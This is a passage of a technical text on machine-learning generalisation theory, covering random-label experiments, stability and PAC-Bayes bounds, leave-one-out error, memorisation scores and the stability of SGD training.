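Bartlett and Mendelson had proposed estimating Rademacher complexity by fitting random labels, so the experiment comes close to measuring it directly. Suppose we give wrong labels to a random half of the training images. A network that fits all the resulting labels has a loss of 1 on the mislabelled half and 0 on the rest, measured against the true labels. No losses between 0 and 1 could correlate better with the random signs, so Rad_S(ℓ∘F) is about 1/2. Randomising 56 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels also makes about half of them wrong, because one random label in ten is correct by chance.

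The Rademacher guarantee adds twice this complexity, or about 1, to the training error, so it is vacuous for the full class of networks, even when the labels are correct.

A smaller class of networks could have a lower complexity, but limiting the weights through weight decay did not stop Inception from fitting random labels. AlexNet failed to fit them with weight decay, which suggests a lower complexity but does not prove it, because training may have missed networks in the class that do fit.

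Bounds that use the norm and margins of the trained network can distinguish true from random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky found that networks trained on random labels had smaller normalised margins than those trained on true labels. Zhang and colleagues doubt that norms alone predict generalisation. Their kernel method fitted the MNIST training set exactly, with a norm of 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the norm to 390 but halved the test error.

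### A lower bound on uniform stability

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and an algorithm always reaches zero training error. Every model is wrong on half of all fresh examples, so the generalisation gap is 1/2 on every training set. The expected gap is at most γ, and therefore

γ ≥ 1/2

But γ is the largest change in loss over all datasets and test points, so it has the same value when the labels are correct. With ten equally likely classes, the same argument gives γ ≥ 0.9. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the 2002 stability theorem bounds the gap only by a number above 490. Sharper theorems cannot make the bound useful, because even the bound on the expected gap is γ, which is at least the 0.9 error rate of random guessing.

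Zhang and colleagues point out, without computing a value for γ, that uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it can't be used to distinguish a network that generalises from one that has memorised noise. They conclude that training a network for many passes over the data is not uniformly stable.

The same problem arises with the margin loss, which made uniform stability useful for support vector machines. The margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so on coin-flip labels its expected value for a fresh example is still at least 1/2. If training raises every training margin above the required ρ, the gap is again at least 1/2. The argument also covers randomised algorithms such as SGD, provided γ refers to the loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices.

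The averaged forms of stability depend on the data distribution D. On random labels, the leave-one-out error would be about 0.9 and the sum β₁ + β₂ of the averaged forms is also at least 0.9, but the sum may be much smaller on the true labels. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (2020) proposes another distribution-dependent form, which still gives exponentially small failure probabilities.

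### Stopping before the network memorises

The lower bound on γ applies only to a procedure that fits random labels. One possible reply is therefore that random labels take longer to fit, so a procedure with a fixed number of steps might fit the true labels but stop before memorising random ones. Zhao makes the related point that training may select models insensitive to single examples even when the model class can fit arbitrary labels.

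For such a procedure, the argument shows only that γ is at least 0.9 minus the average training loss on random labels. Among the stability bounds compared earlier, Feldman and Vondrák's mean-square bound with Chebyshev's inequality allows the largest γ at 95 per cent confidence. For ten classes, it is non-vacuous only if γ is below about 0.05. Training must therefore stop early enough that a network trained for the same number of steps on random labels would still have an average training loss of at least 0.85, barely better than guessing.

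Early stopping need not reduce accuracy. When Inception V3 was trained on the true ImageNet labels without regularisation, its test accuracy reached 63.2 per cent and then fell to 59.8. The same paper found no such benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10. Whether or not early stopping improves accuracy, failure to fit random labels removes only this lower bound, and a guarantee still needs a proof that γ is small.

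The stopping rule could also depend on the data. An algorithm might train until it fits the labels, but return a fixed default model if this takes too long. It would then have no gap on random labels. But if we turn a randomly labelled dataset into a correctly labelled one by replacing one example at a time, at some point the output switches from the default model to a fitted network. That single replacement changes the loss on some inputs by 1, so γ equals 1.

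### What memorising costs in a PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes can avoid this problem because the KL divergence depends on the posterior that training reaches on the actual data. On random labels, the theorem forces this divergence to be large. If the networks drawn from Q fit random ten-class labels without error, their training error is 0 and their population risk is 0.9. Since kl(0 ‖ 0.9) = ln 10, Maurer's form requires, with probability at least 1 − δ,

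KL(Q‖P) ≥ n · ln 10 − ln(2√n/δ)

With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is about 115,000 nats for any prior, or about 2.3 nats per image, which is the information in one random label.

The divergence need not be this large on the true labels. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, weights that moved a distance of 10 gave a divergence of 5,000 nats. With the same noise, they would have to move a distance of 48 to give 115,000 nats. A PAC-Bayes bound of this kind can therefore work on the true labels only if training moves the weights less than it does on random labels, or ends in a region that tolerates more noise, and the random-label experiment rules out neither.

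### Whether one formula can be tight for every algorithm

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any bound could be tight in all cases. It starts from a 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues, who examined more than a dozen proposed bounds and found that none was tight in all cases.

They call a class of models estimable with accuracy ε if some formula, using only the training set and the returned model, comes within ε of the population risk with high probability. The same formula must work for every algorithm that returns models from the class and every distribution whose labels some model in the class fits perfectly. A uniformly tight bound would be such a formula, and adding ε to an accurate estimate gives a tight bound, so either one exists only if the other does.

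Their main negative result is that, for a class of large VC dimension d, no formula achieves an accuracy better than about 1/8 if the training set has at most d/2 examples.

For the proof, draw examples uniformly from d inputs that the class can label in every way, and pick the true labelling at random. Now compare two algorithms:

- One happens to favour the true labelling and returns it whenever it fits the sample, so its risk is 0.
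- The other returns a random labelling among those that fit the sample. As in the earlier argument about infinite VC dimension, it is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its risk is typically at least about 1/4.

Given the sample, every labelling that fits it is equally likely to be the true one. The sample and the returned model therefore have the same joint distribution in both cases. A formula that uses only the sample and the model cannot distinguish the two cases, and for at least one of the algorithms it is off by at least 1/8 with probability close to one half.

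A valid upper bound must cover the risk of the random choice, so it has to be loose for the algorithm that favours the truth. Networks trained on photographs may well be similar, generalising because training favours functions that suit natural images.

The theorem applies to quite small networks. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with about 202,000 weights that can fit any labelling of 100,000 images, so the theorem covers a network of this size trained on 50,000 examples.

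According to Gastpar and colleagues, their theorem applies to Rademacher bounds, norm and margin bounds, and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. A PAC-Bayes bound can still be small on a particular dataset, because the theorem implies only that the same formula must be loose for many other pairs of algorithm and distribution. They illustrate this looseness with a margin bound for linear classifiers, where the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the algorithm favours the true boundary. The algorithm makes no errors, but some inputs lie very close to the boundary, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

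### Formulas that take the algorithm into account

Knowing the algorithm can make its risk easy to estimate. If it always returns the same model, for instance, its training error is an excellent estimate. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also allowed the formula to use a full description of the algorithm. They found that if an algorithm learns certain subsets of a rich class well, no bound on its risk can be tight for every distribution over the class.

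The example uses parity functions, which output whether the number of 1s in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd or even. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a returned parity has a risk of either 0 or 1/2. Suppose the true function is a random parity of the first n + 1 bits, and the algorithm prefers parities that ignore the first bit. Each of the n training examples gives one linear equation in n + 1 unknowns, one for whether each bit belongs to the subset.

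With probability above 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.285, exactly two parities fit the sample, and only one of them uses the first bit. The algorithm returns the other one. Both are equally likely to be the true parity, so the risk is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, and any estimate of it is off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. Any formula for estimating the risk is therefore off by at least 1/4 with probability above 0.14, even if it is designed with full knowledge of the algorithm.

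The trade-off is clearer with 11 labels instead of two. When the true function is of the preferred kind, the algorithm finds it about nine times in ten. But over both kinds of function, any estimate of the algorithm's risk is off by about 0.45 or more with probability above 0.4.

Neural networks can represent parities, and SGD can learn suitable sets of them with some specially designed architectures. The theorem is therefore relevant to some networks, but this does not show that networks trained on images face the same ambiguity.

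### Stability as the dividing line

The parity learner is highly unstable because removing one example can leave it with two parities of the preferred kind to choose from, and a wrong choice raises its risk from 0 to 1/2. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show more generally, in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, that some preferences make algorithms unstable and rule out tight bounds, and that sufficiently stable algorithms have tight bounds.

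One of their negative results concerns algorithms that return a function from a particular set whenever some function in that set fits the sample. If the class has a large VC dimension d and there are at most √d/10 examples, then for a suitable set and family of distributions, every estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. For 50,000 examples, the result requires a VC dimension of at least 250 billion. The slides for the paper list the range between √d and d examples as an open question.

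The positive result requires the loss to change little when several examples are removed at once. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimator behind it, which trains a model on n − k examples, tests it on the remaining k, and uses the result as an estimate for the model trained on all n. With k = 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality puts the test result within 0.043 of the first model's risk at 95 per cent confidence. Stability then only has to ensure that the two models have similar risk.

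This condition is much weaker than uniform stability. On random ten-class labels, every model has a risk of 0.9, so removing examples cannot change the risk. The estimator would correctly return about 0.9, even though γ is at least 0.9 and the training error is 0. However, it explains no more than an ordinary test-set bound.

The 2025 paper also relates tight bounds to the conditional variance of the loss, which measures how much the risk can still vary once the sample is known. In the ambiguous parity case, the risk is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1/4 and no estimate can have a root-mean-square error below that. It is still an open question whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

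Feldman and colleagues give a simpler case in which estimation is impossible. The sample has n examples, each with 2ⁿ + 1 binary features. One feature is always 1, and the others are fair coin flips. The task is to estimate the true average of the feature with the highest sample average. With probability about 0.37, exactly one of the coin-flip features also equals 1 on all n examples. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether the selected feature's true average is 1 or 1/2.

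The risk can sometimes be estimated even when a predictor memorises its training data. Feldman and colleagues study predictors that consist of a base classifier and a list of memorised exceptions. These predictors have zero training error even on random labels. They estimate the risk as the share of training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and whose input occurs only once in the sample. If the base classifier comes from a class of VC dimension v, the mean-square error of this estimate is of order v · ln(n/v)/n for every distribution. The method requires knowing which part of the predictor is the base classifier, and a trained network does not come separated into a base classifier and exceptions.

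### Other readings of the negative results

Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for. *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (2023) gives a bound whose complexity term depends on the data distribution. The bound is tight for interpolating models over a finite class, but the distribution is unknown in practice.

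They also acknowledge that "a variety of scholarly positions exist" on what their theorems mean for published bounds. Their definition of an overparameterised setting requires that no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration, and this may not hold in the cases that matter in practice. Some published bounds may also depend on the algorithm or the distribution in ways the theorems don't cover. Uniform tightness may also be the wrong goal, since anyone can compute a bound for a particular trained network and compare it with the test error.

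## When the model fits its training data perfectly: leave-one-out error against training error

A model that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of 0, whether it has learned the task or memorised random labels. Leave-one-out error can distinguish these cases because each example is used to test a model trained without that example. The stability guarantees for the two errors therefore give very different results for interpolating models.

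The leave-one-out guarantee from Chebyshev's inequality needs only hypothesis stability, β₁. The training-error guarantee also needs pointwise hypothesis stability, β₂, which is the average change in loss on an example when we remove it. An interpolating model has no loss on its training examples, so

β₂ = E ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ) = E R(A(S∖i))

When the model fits its training data perfectly, β₂ equals the average risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Proving that β₂ is small therefore already proves that this risk is small, so the guarantee adds nothing.

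### The one-nearest-neighbour rule

The one-nearest-neighbour rule interpolates whenever the inputs are distinct, since every training input is its own nearest neighbour. Its hypothesis stability is at most 1/n for every distribution. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the leave-one-out guarantee is

R ≤ R_loo + √( (1 + 6) / (2 · 10,000 · 0.05) ) ≈ R_loo + 0.084

Now let the labels be fair coin flips. The risk is 1/2 and the training error is 0. A left-out example gets the label of its nearest neighbour, which is wrong half the time, so the leave-one-out error is close to 1/2, with a standard deviation of at most 0.007. The leave-one-out guarantee then bounds the risk by about 0.58, which is vacuous, as it should be, because no rule can beat guessing on these labels. The training-error guarantee has β₂ = 1/2 and bounds the risk by 5.5.

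On an easier task with a risk of 0.03, the leave-one-out guarantee gives about 0.11. The training-error guarantee gives 1.34, even if we know the exact value of β₂.

For a vote among the k nearest neighbours, Devroye and Wagner proved that β₁ is at most (4/n)√(k/2π), which is smaller than k/n when k ≥ 3. With k = 25, this reduces the added term from 0.39 to 0.22. The bound on β₁ still grows with k, which Bousquet and Elisseeff found counter-intuitive, since a vote among more neighbours should be less sensitive to noise. Devroye and Wagner's exponential bounds do not depend on k.

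### When leave-one-out error is reliable

Without hypothesis stability, leave-one-out error can be far from the risk on every sample. Kearns and Ron give an example in which the inputs are the numbers 0 to N − 1, arranged in a circle, and the true label is always 0. The algorithm labels half of the circle 1, and the sum of the training inputs determines which half. The risk is always 1/2. But when we leave out an example, its predicted label depends only on the sum of all n inputs, so all n predictions are the same. The leave-one-out error is therefore 1 on about half of all samples and 0 on the rest. This happens even though the class has a VC dimension of only 2 and the error stability is perfect, since removing an example never changes the risk.

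Interpolation can provide hypothesis stability if the labels contain no noise. Suppose the true labelling belongs to a class of VC dimension d, and the algorithm always returns a member of the class that fits the sample. By uniform convergence, the models trained on n and n − 1 examples both disagree with the true labelling on a fraction of inputs of order (d/n) ln(n/d). They therefore disagree with each other on at most about twice that fraction, which bounds β₁.

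For noisy labels, Kearns and Ron proved what they call a sanity-check bound, which shows that leave-one-out error is not much worse than training error as an estimate of risk. It applies to any algorithm that minimises training error over the class. For such an algorithm, leaving out an example never lowers the loss on it, so the leave-one-out error is at least the training error. Uniform convergence keeps the training error from falling far below the risk, and hence the leave-one-out error too. The leave-one-out error can't often be far above the risk either, because on average it equals the risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

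|R_loo − R| ≤ (8/δ) · √( (d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2) / n )

The factor 1/δ makes the sanity-check bound very loose. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 17.7, while the uniform convergence bound for training error is 0.19. With the same d and δ, the sanity-check bound falls below 1 only after about 4.9 million examples.

Bagging can make an unstable algorithm stable. It trains many copies of the algorithm on random subsets of the data, called bags, and averages their predictions. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) prove in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* that this works for any algorithm with bounded predictions, on any dataset. Suppose predictions lie between 0 and 1 and each example is included in a bag independently with probability 1/2. Leaving out an example then changes the averaged prediction at a test point by twice the covariance between a bag's prediction and the presence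 of that example in the bag. Because examples are included independently, a bag's prediction can't correlate strongly with the presence of many of them, so the squared change, averaged over which example is left out, is at most 1/(4n).

For a loss with slope at most 1, this gives β₁ ≤ 1/(2√n) with no assumption about the algorithm or the data. In the leave-one-out guarantee, this bound adds 0.55 for 10,000 examples and 0.17 for a million. The guarantee therefore covers bagged networks of any size, but the added term shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

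Soloff and colleagues point out that this stability does not extend to the training examples. If we bag the one-nearest-neighbour rule on coin-flip labels, each example's label determines the prediction at that example in half of the bags. Leaving the example out changes the prediction at that example by 1/4 on average, however large n is.

### Memorisation scores

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses the same comparison to define how much an algorithm memorises a single label:

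mem(i) = P(A(S) predicts yᵢ at xᵢ) − P(A(S∖i) predicts yᵢ at xᵢ)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it was trained on that example. A score near 0 usually means the other examples already determine the label.

Under the 0-1 loss, mem(i) is the expected loss on example i when we leave it out, minus its expected loss when we include it. Averaging over the sample gives

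(1/n) · [mem(1) + … + mem(n)] = R_loo(S) − R_S(A(S))

where both errors are averages over the randomness of training. In expectation over samples, the right-hand side is the generalisation gap, apart from the small difference between training on n and on n − 1 examples. (Feldman's paper prints this expected version with the sign reversed.) For an interpolating model, the average memorisation score is the leave-one-out error. A network with perfect training accuracy and 76 per cent test accuracy must therefore have an average score of about 0.24.

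### Why accuracy may require memorisation

Feldman argues that memorisation, which classical theory treats as a failure to regularise, can be necessary when a large share of the data consists of rare cases, such as unusual bird species among photographs labelled "bird".

In the simplest version of the argument, there are N possible inputs, and an algorithm can't predict the label of an input it has not seen. It doesn't know how frequent each input is, only the general distribution of frequencies. Suppose an input occurs exactly once in the sample. An input of frequency α does so with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so by Bayes' rule its expected frequency is

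τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

An algorithm that gets the label of such a singleton wrong adds τ₁ to its expected risk.

Feldman evaluates this for a Zipf distribution, where the i-th most common input has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 inputs and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17 per cent of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, guessing on the singletons raises the error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of 15 per cent. If no input has a frequency near 1/n, τ₁ is negligible, so memorising singletons has almost no benefit.

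An algorithm can't tell which singletons are useful to memorise. Suppose half of the probability is spread over n/2 inputs of frequency 1/n, and the other half over n²/2 inputs of frequency 1/n², with two equally likely labels. In a large sample, about 68 per cent of the examples are singletons, and only about a quarter of these come from the more frequent group. Memorising the others doesn't help. An algorithm that memorises every label has a risk of 0.34, compared with 0.43 for one that guesses on all singletons.

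A bound that adds a stability or complexity term to the training error does not favour memorisation here, because fitting one more singleton lowers the training error by at most 1/n and raises the other term by about as much. Feldman's conclusion that no valid bound can guide the choice without knowledge of the frequencies is too strong, because inputs that occur twice provide some of this knowledge. If we leave out one copy, the other becomes a singleton, and an algorithm that memorises singletons predicts the left-out label correctly. The leave-one-out errors of the two algorithms are therefore about 0.34 and 0.43, the same as their risks.

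When no input ever repeats, changing a model's predictions at exactly its training inputs does not affect its risk, so fitting those inputs cannot by itself lower the risk. Feldman therefore adds the assumption that the data consist of many subpopulations and that a model's prediction on one example usually extends to the rest of its subpopulation. Nearest-neighbour rules behave this way if the subpopulations are far apart, and Feldman proves a similar result for linear classifiers in high dimensions. It is a plausible conjecture that neural networks also behave this way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear how far these theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

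The theory also predicts that enforcing stability lowers accuracy. Differentially private training strictly limits how much one example can affect the distribution of trained models, so it cannot memorise individual labels. Feldman cites models whose accuracy was 99.2 per cent on MNIST without privacy and 98 per cent with it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures were 92.8 and 82.7 per cent. The noise that private training adds may account for part of this difference.

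### Measurements on image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Measuring every score directly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about five million training runs for 50,000 examples. They instead trained 4,000 models on random 70 per cent subsets of the data (2,000 for ImageNet). For each example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it, so every run contributed to every score. They bound the root-mean-square error by 0.035 for 4,000 runs and 0.049 for 2,000.

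These estimates are for models trained on 70 per cent of the data. On CIFAR-100, those models averaged 72.3 per cent test accuracy, compared with about 76 per cent for models trained on the full training set. The scores therefore overstate the average memorisation of a network trained on all the data, by nearly 4 percentage points if both kinds of model fit their training data perfectly.

On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. The highly memorised images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, as the theory predicts.

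Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised training images that each raised accuracy on some test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training–test pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Share of test images affected | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Affected test images that depend on a single training image | 31 of 33 | 774 of 888 | 1,298 of 1,462 |

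Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72 to 45 per cent. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, almost entirely because of those images. This is strong evidence that memorising single examples helps on similar test images. Some of the benefit is an artefact of data collection, because pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had influences below that level.

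*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tests the theory on language tasks instead of images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Leave-one-out error without retraining

For some methods, one trained model is enough to compute the leave-one-out error exactly. Consider least squares, with or without a penalty λ‖f‖² added to the sum of squared errors. The fitted values are linear in the labels, f(xᵢ) = hᵢ₁y₁ + … + hᵢₙyₙ, and the weight hᵢᵢ measures how strongly example i pulls the prediction towards its own label. If f∖i is the model trained without example i, then

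yᵢ − f∖i(xᵢ) = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

To prove this, put the left-out example back, but change its label to f∖i(xᵢ). The model f∖i fits this example exactly and was already optimal for the others, so refitting returns f∖i again. Its prediction at xᵢ must therefore satisfy

f∖i(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) − hᵢᵢyᵢ + hᵢᵢf∖i(xᵢ)

Solving for f∖i(xᵢ) gives the formula.

We can check the formula on a model that predicts the mean of the labels. For the labels 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3, the residuals are −2, −1 and 3, and every hᵢᵢ is 1/3. Dividing each residual by 1 − hᵢᵢ = 2/3 gives leave-one-out errors of −3, −1.5 and 4.5. Leaving out the 1 directly gives a mean of 4 and an error of −3, and the other two errors also match. The mean squared error is 4.67 on the training data and 10.5 with leave-one-out.

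*On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) uses a related formula from Miller (1974) for the change in a linear model's whole weight vector. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) traces the kernel version to Stone (1974) and extends it to classification accuracy with several classes.

An interpolating model has zero residuals and hᵢᵢ = 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. Bachmann and colleagues resolve this by letting the penalty go to zero. If K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and is invertible, the leave-one-out residual tends to

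(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

For example, suppose two inputs have labels 1 and −1, and each has kernel value 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. A model trained on only the second example predicts −0.5 at the first input, an error of 1.5. The formula also gives 1.5, although the model trained on both examples has zero training error.

### Kernel models of wide networks

The formula is relevant to neural networks because very wide networks trained with small learning rates behave almost like a kernel method, using what is called the neural tangent kernel. Bachmann and colleagues computed leave-one-out error for the infinitely wide version of a five-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It followed the test error closely from about 500 examples upwards, and very precisely at 20,000. When they randomised more of the labels, the leave-one-out error rose with the test error. To measure performance on the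 true task, they trained on the noisy labels but scored each left-out prediction against the clean one. This is useful for studying the effect of noise, but it requires access to the clean labels.

Leave-one-out error also reproduced double descent, in which test error peaks when a model becomes just large enough to interpolate, then falls again as the model grows. When the top layer of a network with random lower layers was trained on 5,000 MNIST images, leave-one-out error and test error both peaked at a width of about 5,000. A theorem explains the peak under the assumption that the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix point in random directions. When the matrix is one dimension short of full rank, the mean squared training error is about 1/n on average, or 0.0002 here. But the leave-one-out formula divides by 1 − hᵢᵢ, which is extremely small for many examples, so the leave-one-out loss grows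 in proportion to n. Under this assumption, it would exceed 2,000 here more often than not.

Finally, they took networks trained on ImageNet and retrained only the top layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Test accuracy | Leave-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| AlexNet | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| VGG16 | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The agreement is good, but in all these experiments the kernel or the lower layers were fixed before the model saw the examples being left out. In ordinary training, the lower layers learn from those examples too. Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100, then kept its lower layers fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets, which was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network. Only 38 training examples then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they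 retrained the whole network. The lower layers had already placed memorised images close to others with the same label. Applying the closed-form formula to such a last layer would therefore greatly underestimate the leave-one-out error.

### Risk bounds from leave-one-out error alone

Leave-one-out arguments can also bound the risk before anyone sees the data. The classical example is the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which applies when some model in a class of VC dimension d labels every example correctly.

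Given n labelled examples and one new input, the algorithm lists every way the class can label these n + 1 inputs. It joins two labellings by an edge if they differ at exactly one input. For a class of VC dimension d, it can direct the edges so that at most d lead away from any labelling. If the n known labels leave two possible labels for the new input, an edge joins the two corresponding labellings, and the algorithm picks the labelling the edge points to. It is wrong only when this edge leads away from the true labelling.

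If we leave out each of the n + 1 inputs in turn, the algorithm makes at most d mistakes, so the leave-one-out error is at most d/(n + 1) on every sample. This error is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk after n examples, so that risk is also at most d/(n + 1). For thresholds on a line, d = 1, so with 10,000 examples the expected risk is at most 0.0001. The bound holds only in expectation, and the algorithm has to build a new graph for every input it labels.

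Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, connect this kind of argument with the information-theoretic relatives of PAC-Bayes. Draw n + 1 examples, leave out a random one, train on the rest and record the losses on all n + 1. Their measure is the mutual information between these losses and the position of the left-out example, given the n + 1 examples. Call it I, in nats. For any interpolating algorithm with a loss between 0 and 1, the expected risk is at most

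I / ln(n + 1)

The proof is short for the 0-1 loss. Any error must be on the left-out example, so seeing one reveals that example's position and gives ln(n + 1) nats of information. If there is no error, someone who doesn't know the examples learns nothing about the position. On average, they therefore gain exactly the expected risk times ln(n + 1) nats. Someone who knows the examples gains at least as much on average. For instance, if they know the algorithm would err on the third example when it is left out, seeing no error tells them that the third was not left out.

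The bound is never above 1, and Haghifam and colleagues show that leave-one-out error limits how loose it can be. If the expected risk is R, the bound is at most R + H(R)/ln(n + 1), where H(R) is the entropy in nats of a coin that lands heads with probability R. With 10,000 examples and a risk of 0.05, the bound lies between 0.05 and 0.072. For the one-inclusion graph, the bound matches the optimal rate of d/n up to a constant. This holds even for thresholds, for which Livni and Moran proved that PAC-Bayes bounds fail.

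For algorithms that do not interpolate, the expected gap is at most √(2I). In *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*, Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022) define an easily computed variant and report non-vacuous values for large-scale image classification.

### The cost of leaving one out

Without a closed form, computing leave-one-out error exactly takes n retrainings, which is more than a million for ImageNet. We can instead estimate it by leaving out a random sample of the examples, one at a time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 retrainings estimate the error to within 0.043 at 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the training set.

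Approximations that take less compute add their own error, and a guarantee has to include a bound on it. Feldman and Zhang's subsampling has such a bound, but it applies to models trained on less data. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example by using the derivatives of the loss at the trained weights. They assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but a network trained for a fixed number of steps may not have reached one.

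Even 1,000 retrainings are hard to justify when data are plentiful, because a test set of 1,000 examples gives the same precision with a single training run. Leave-one-out error is worth computing mainly when examples are too scarce to hold out, or when a formula gives it without retraining.

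## Whether neural network training is stable

Nearest neighbours and the exact minimisers of convex, penalised objectives have proven stability constants. Neural network training, however, usually runs a limited number of SGD steps on a non-convex loss, so its stability constant has to come from analysing those steps.

### Two runs that differ in one example

At step t, SGD picks a random training example z and moves the weights w against the gradient of the loss on it, with step size α_t:

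w ← w − α_t · ∇ℓ(w, z)

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) compare two runs that start from the same weights and pick examples from the same positions in the same order, but use training sets that differ in one example. They assume that the loss has Lipschitz constant G in the weights, so no gradient is longer than G, and that the loss is smooth, meaning that between any two weight vectors the gradient changes by at most M times the distance between them.

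When SGD picks the differing example, each run moves by at most α_tG, so the distance between the runs grows by at most 2α_tG. This happens with probability 1/n at each step. At every other step, both runs use the same example. Let u and v be their weights and g the difference between their gradients. For a smooth convex loss, the inner product of g and u − v is at least ‖g‖²/M, and expanding the square gives

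‖u − v − α_t g‖² ≤ ‖u − v‖² − α_t(2/M − α_t)‖g‖²

If α_t is at most 2/M, a step on a common example therefore never pushes the runs apart. Only the rare steps on the differing example count, and after T steps the expected distance is at most (2G/n)(α₁ + … + α_T). Multiplying by G converts this distance into a difference in loss:

γ ≤ (2G²/n) · (α₁ + … + α_T)

Here γ refers to the loss averaged over SGD's random picks, and it bounds the expected gap. The number of parameters does not appear.

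Suppose G = 1 and SGD makes ten passes over the data with a constant step size of 0.01. The step sizes over the 10n steps sum to 0.1n, so γ is at most 0.2 for any n. Twenty passes raise the bound to 0.4, and fifty raise it to 1, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. More data lowers the bound only if the sum of the step sizes grows more slowly than n.

Smaller steps also reduce the training error more slowly. Hardt and colleagues find the step size that best balances training error against stability for the average of all the weight vectors that SGD visits, for which the bound on γ is half as large. If G = 1 and SGD starts at distance 1 from the weights with the lowest training error, the average population risk exceeds that training error by at most √((n + 2T)/(nT)). With 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.0173 after one pass and 0.0145 after ten, and it never falls below 0.0141. The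 best step size for ten passes is about 0.0007. A classical analysis of a single pass bounds the excess over the best population risk by 0.01. Extra passes therefore need not do much harm, but the stability analysis does not show that they help.

With a penalty on the norm, the loss becomes λ-strongly convex, and every step on a common example shrinks the distance between the two runs' weights by a factor of 1 − αλ. Earlier differences therefore decay, and γ is at most 2G²/(λn) however long training lasts. The stability of penalised methods thus extends to solvers that stop before reaching the minimum.

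### Losses with corners

The hinge loss and ReLU networks are not smooth. For a convex loss with corners, we know only that the inner product of g and u − v is not negative, so a step on a common example can add up to (2αG)² to the squared distance. With a constant step size α, the same kind of argument gives

γ ≤ 2αG²√T + 4αG²T/n

For the ten passes above with n = 10,000, the first term alone is 6.3, compared with 0.2 in the smooth case. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) proves sharp upper and lower bounds for this setting. The lower bounds show that SGD can be less stable on such losses, so a better proof cannot remove the difference.

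Taking many more, much smaller steps reduces the first term. If the step sizes add up to 100, the term is 0.63 when SGD spreads them over ten passes and 0.02 when it spreads them over 10,000. Convex losses with corners can therefore still have useful stability guarantees, though 10,000 passes take an enormous amount of computation.

### What breaks without convexity

Suppose the loss near some point is −(M/2)w² in a single weight w, with a maximum at w = 0. A gradient step of size α_t multiplies w by 1 + α_tM, so two runs on opposite sides of the maximum move apart even when they use the same example. In general, a step on a common example can multiply the distance between two runs by 1 + α_tM, and the total growth over T steps can reach exp(M(α₁ + … + α_T)). With M = 1 and 100,000 steps of size 0.01, that is e¹⁰⁰⁰.

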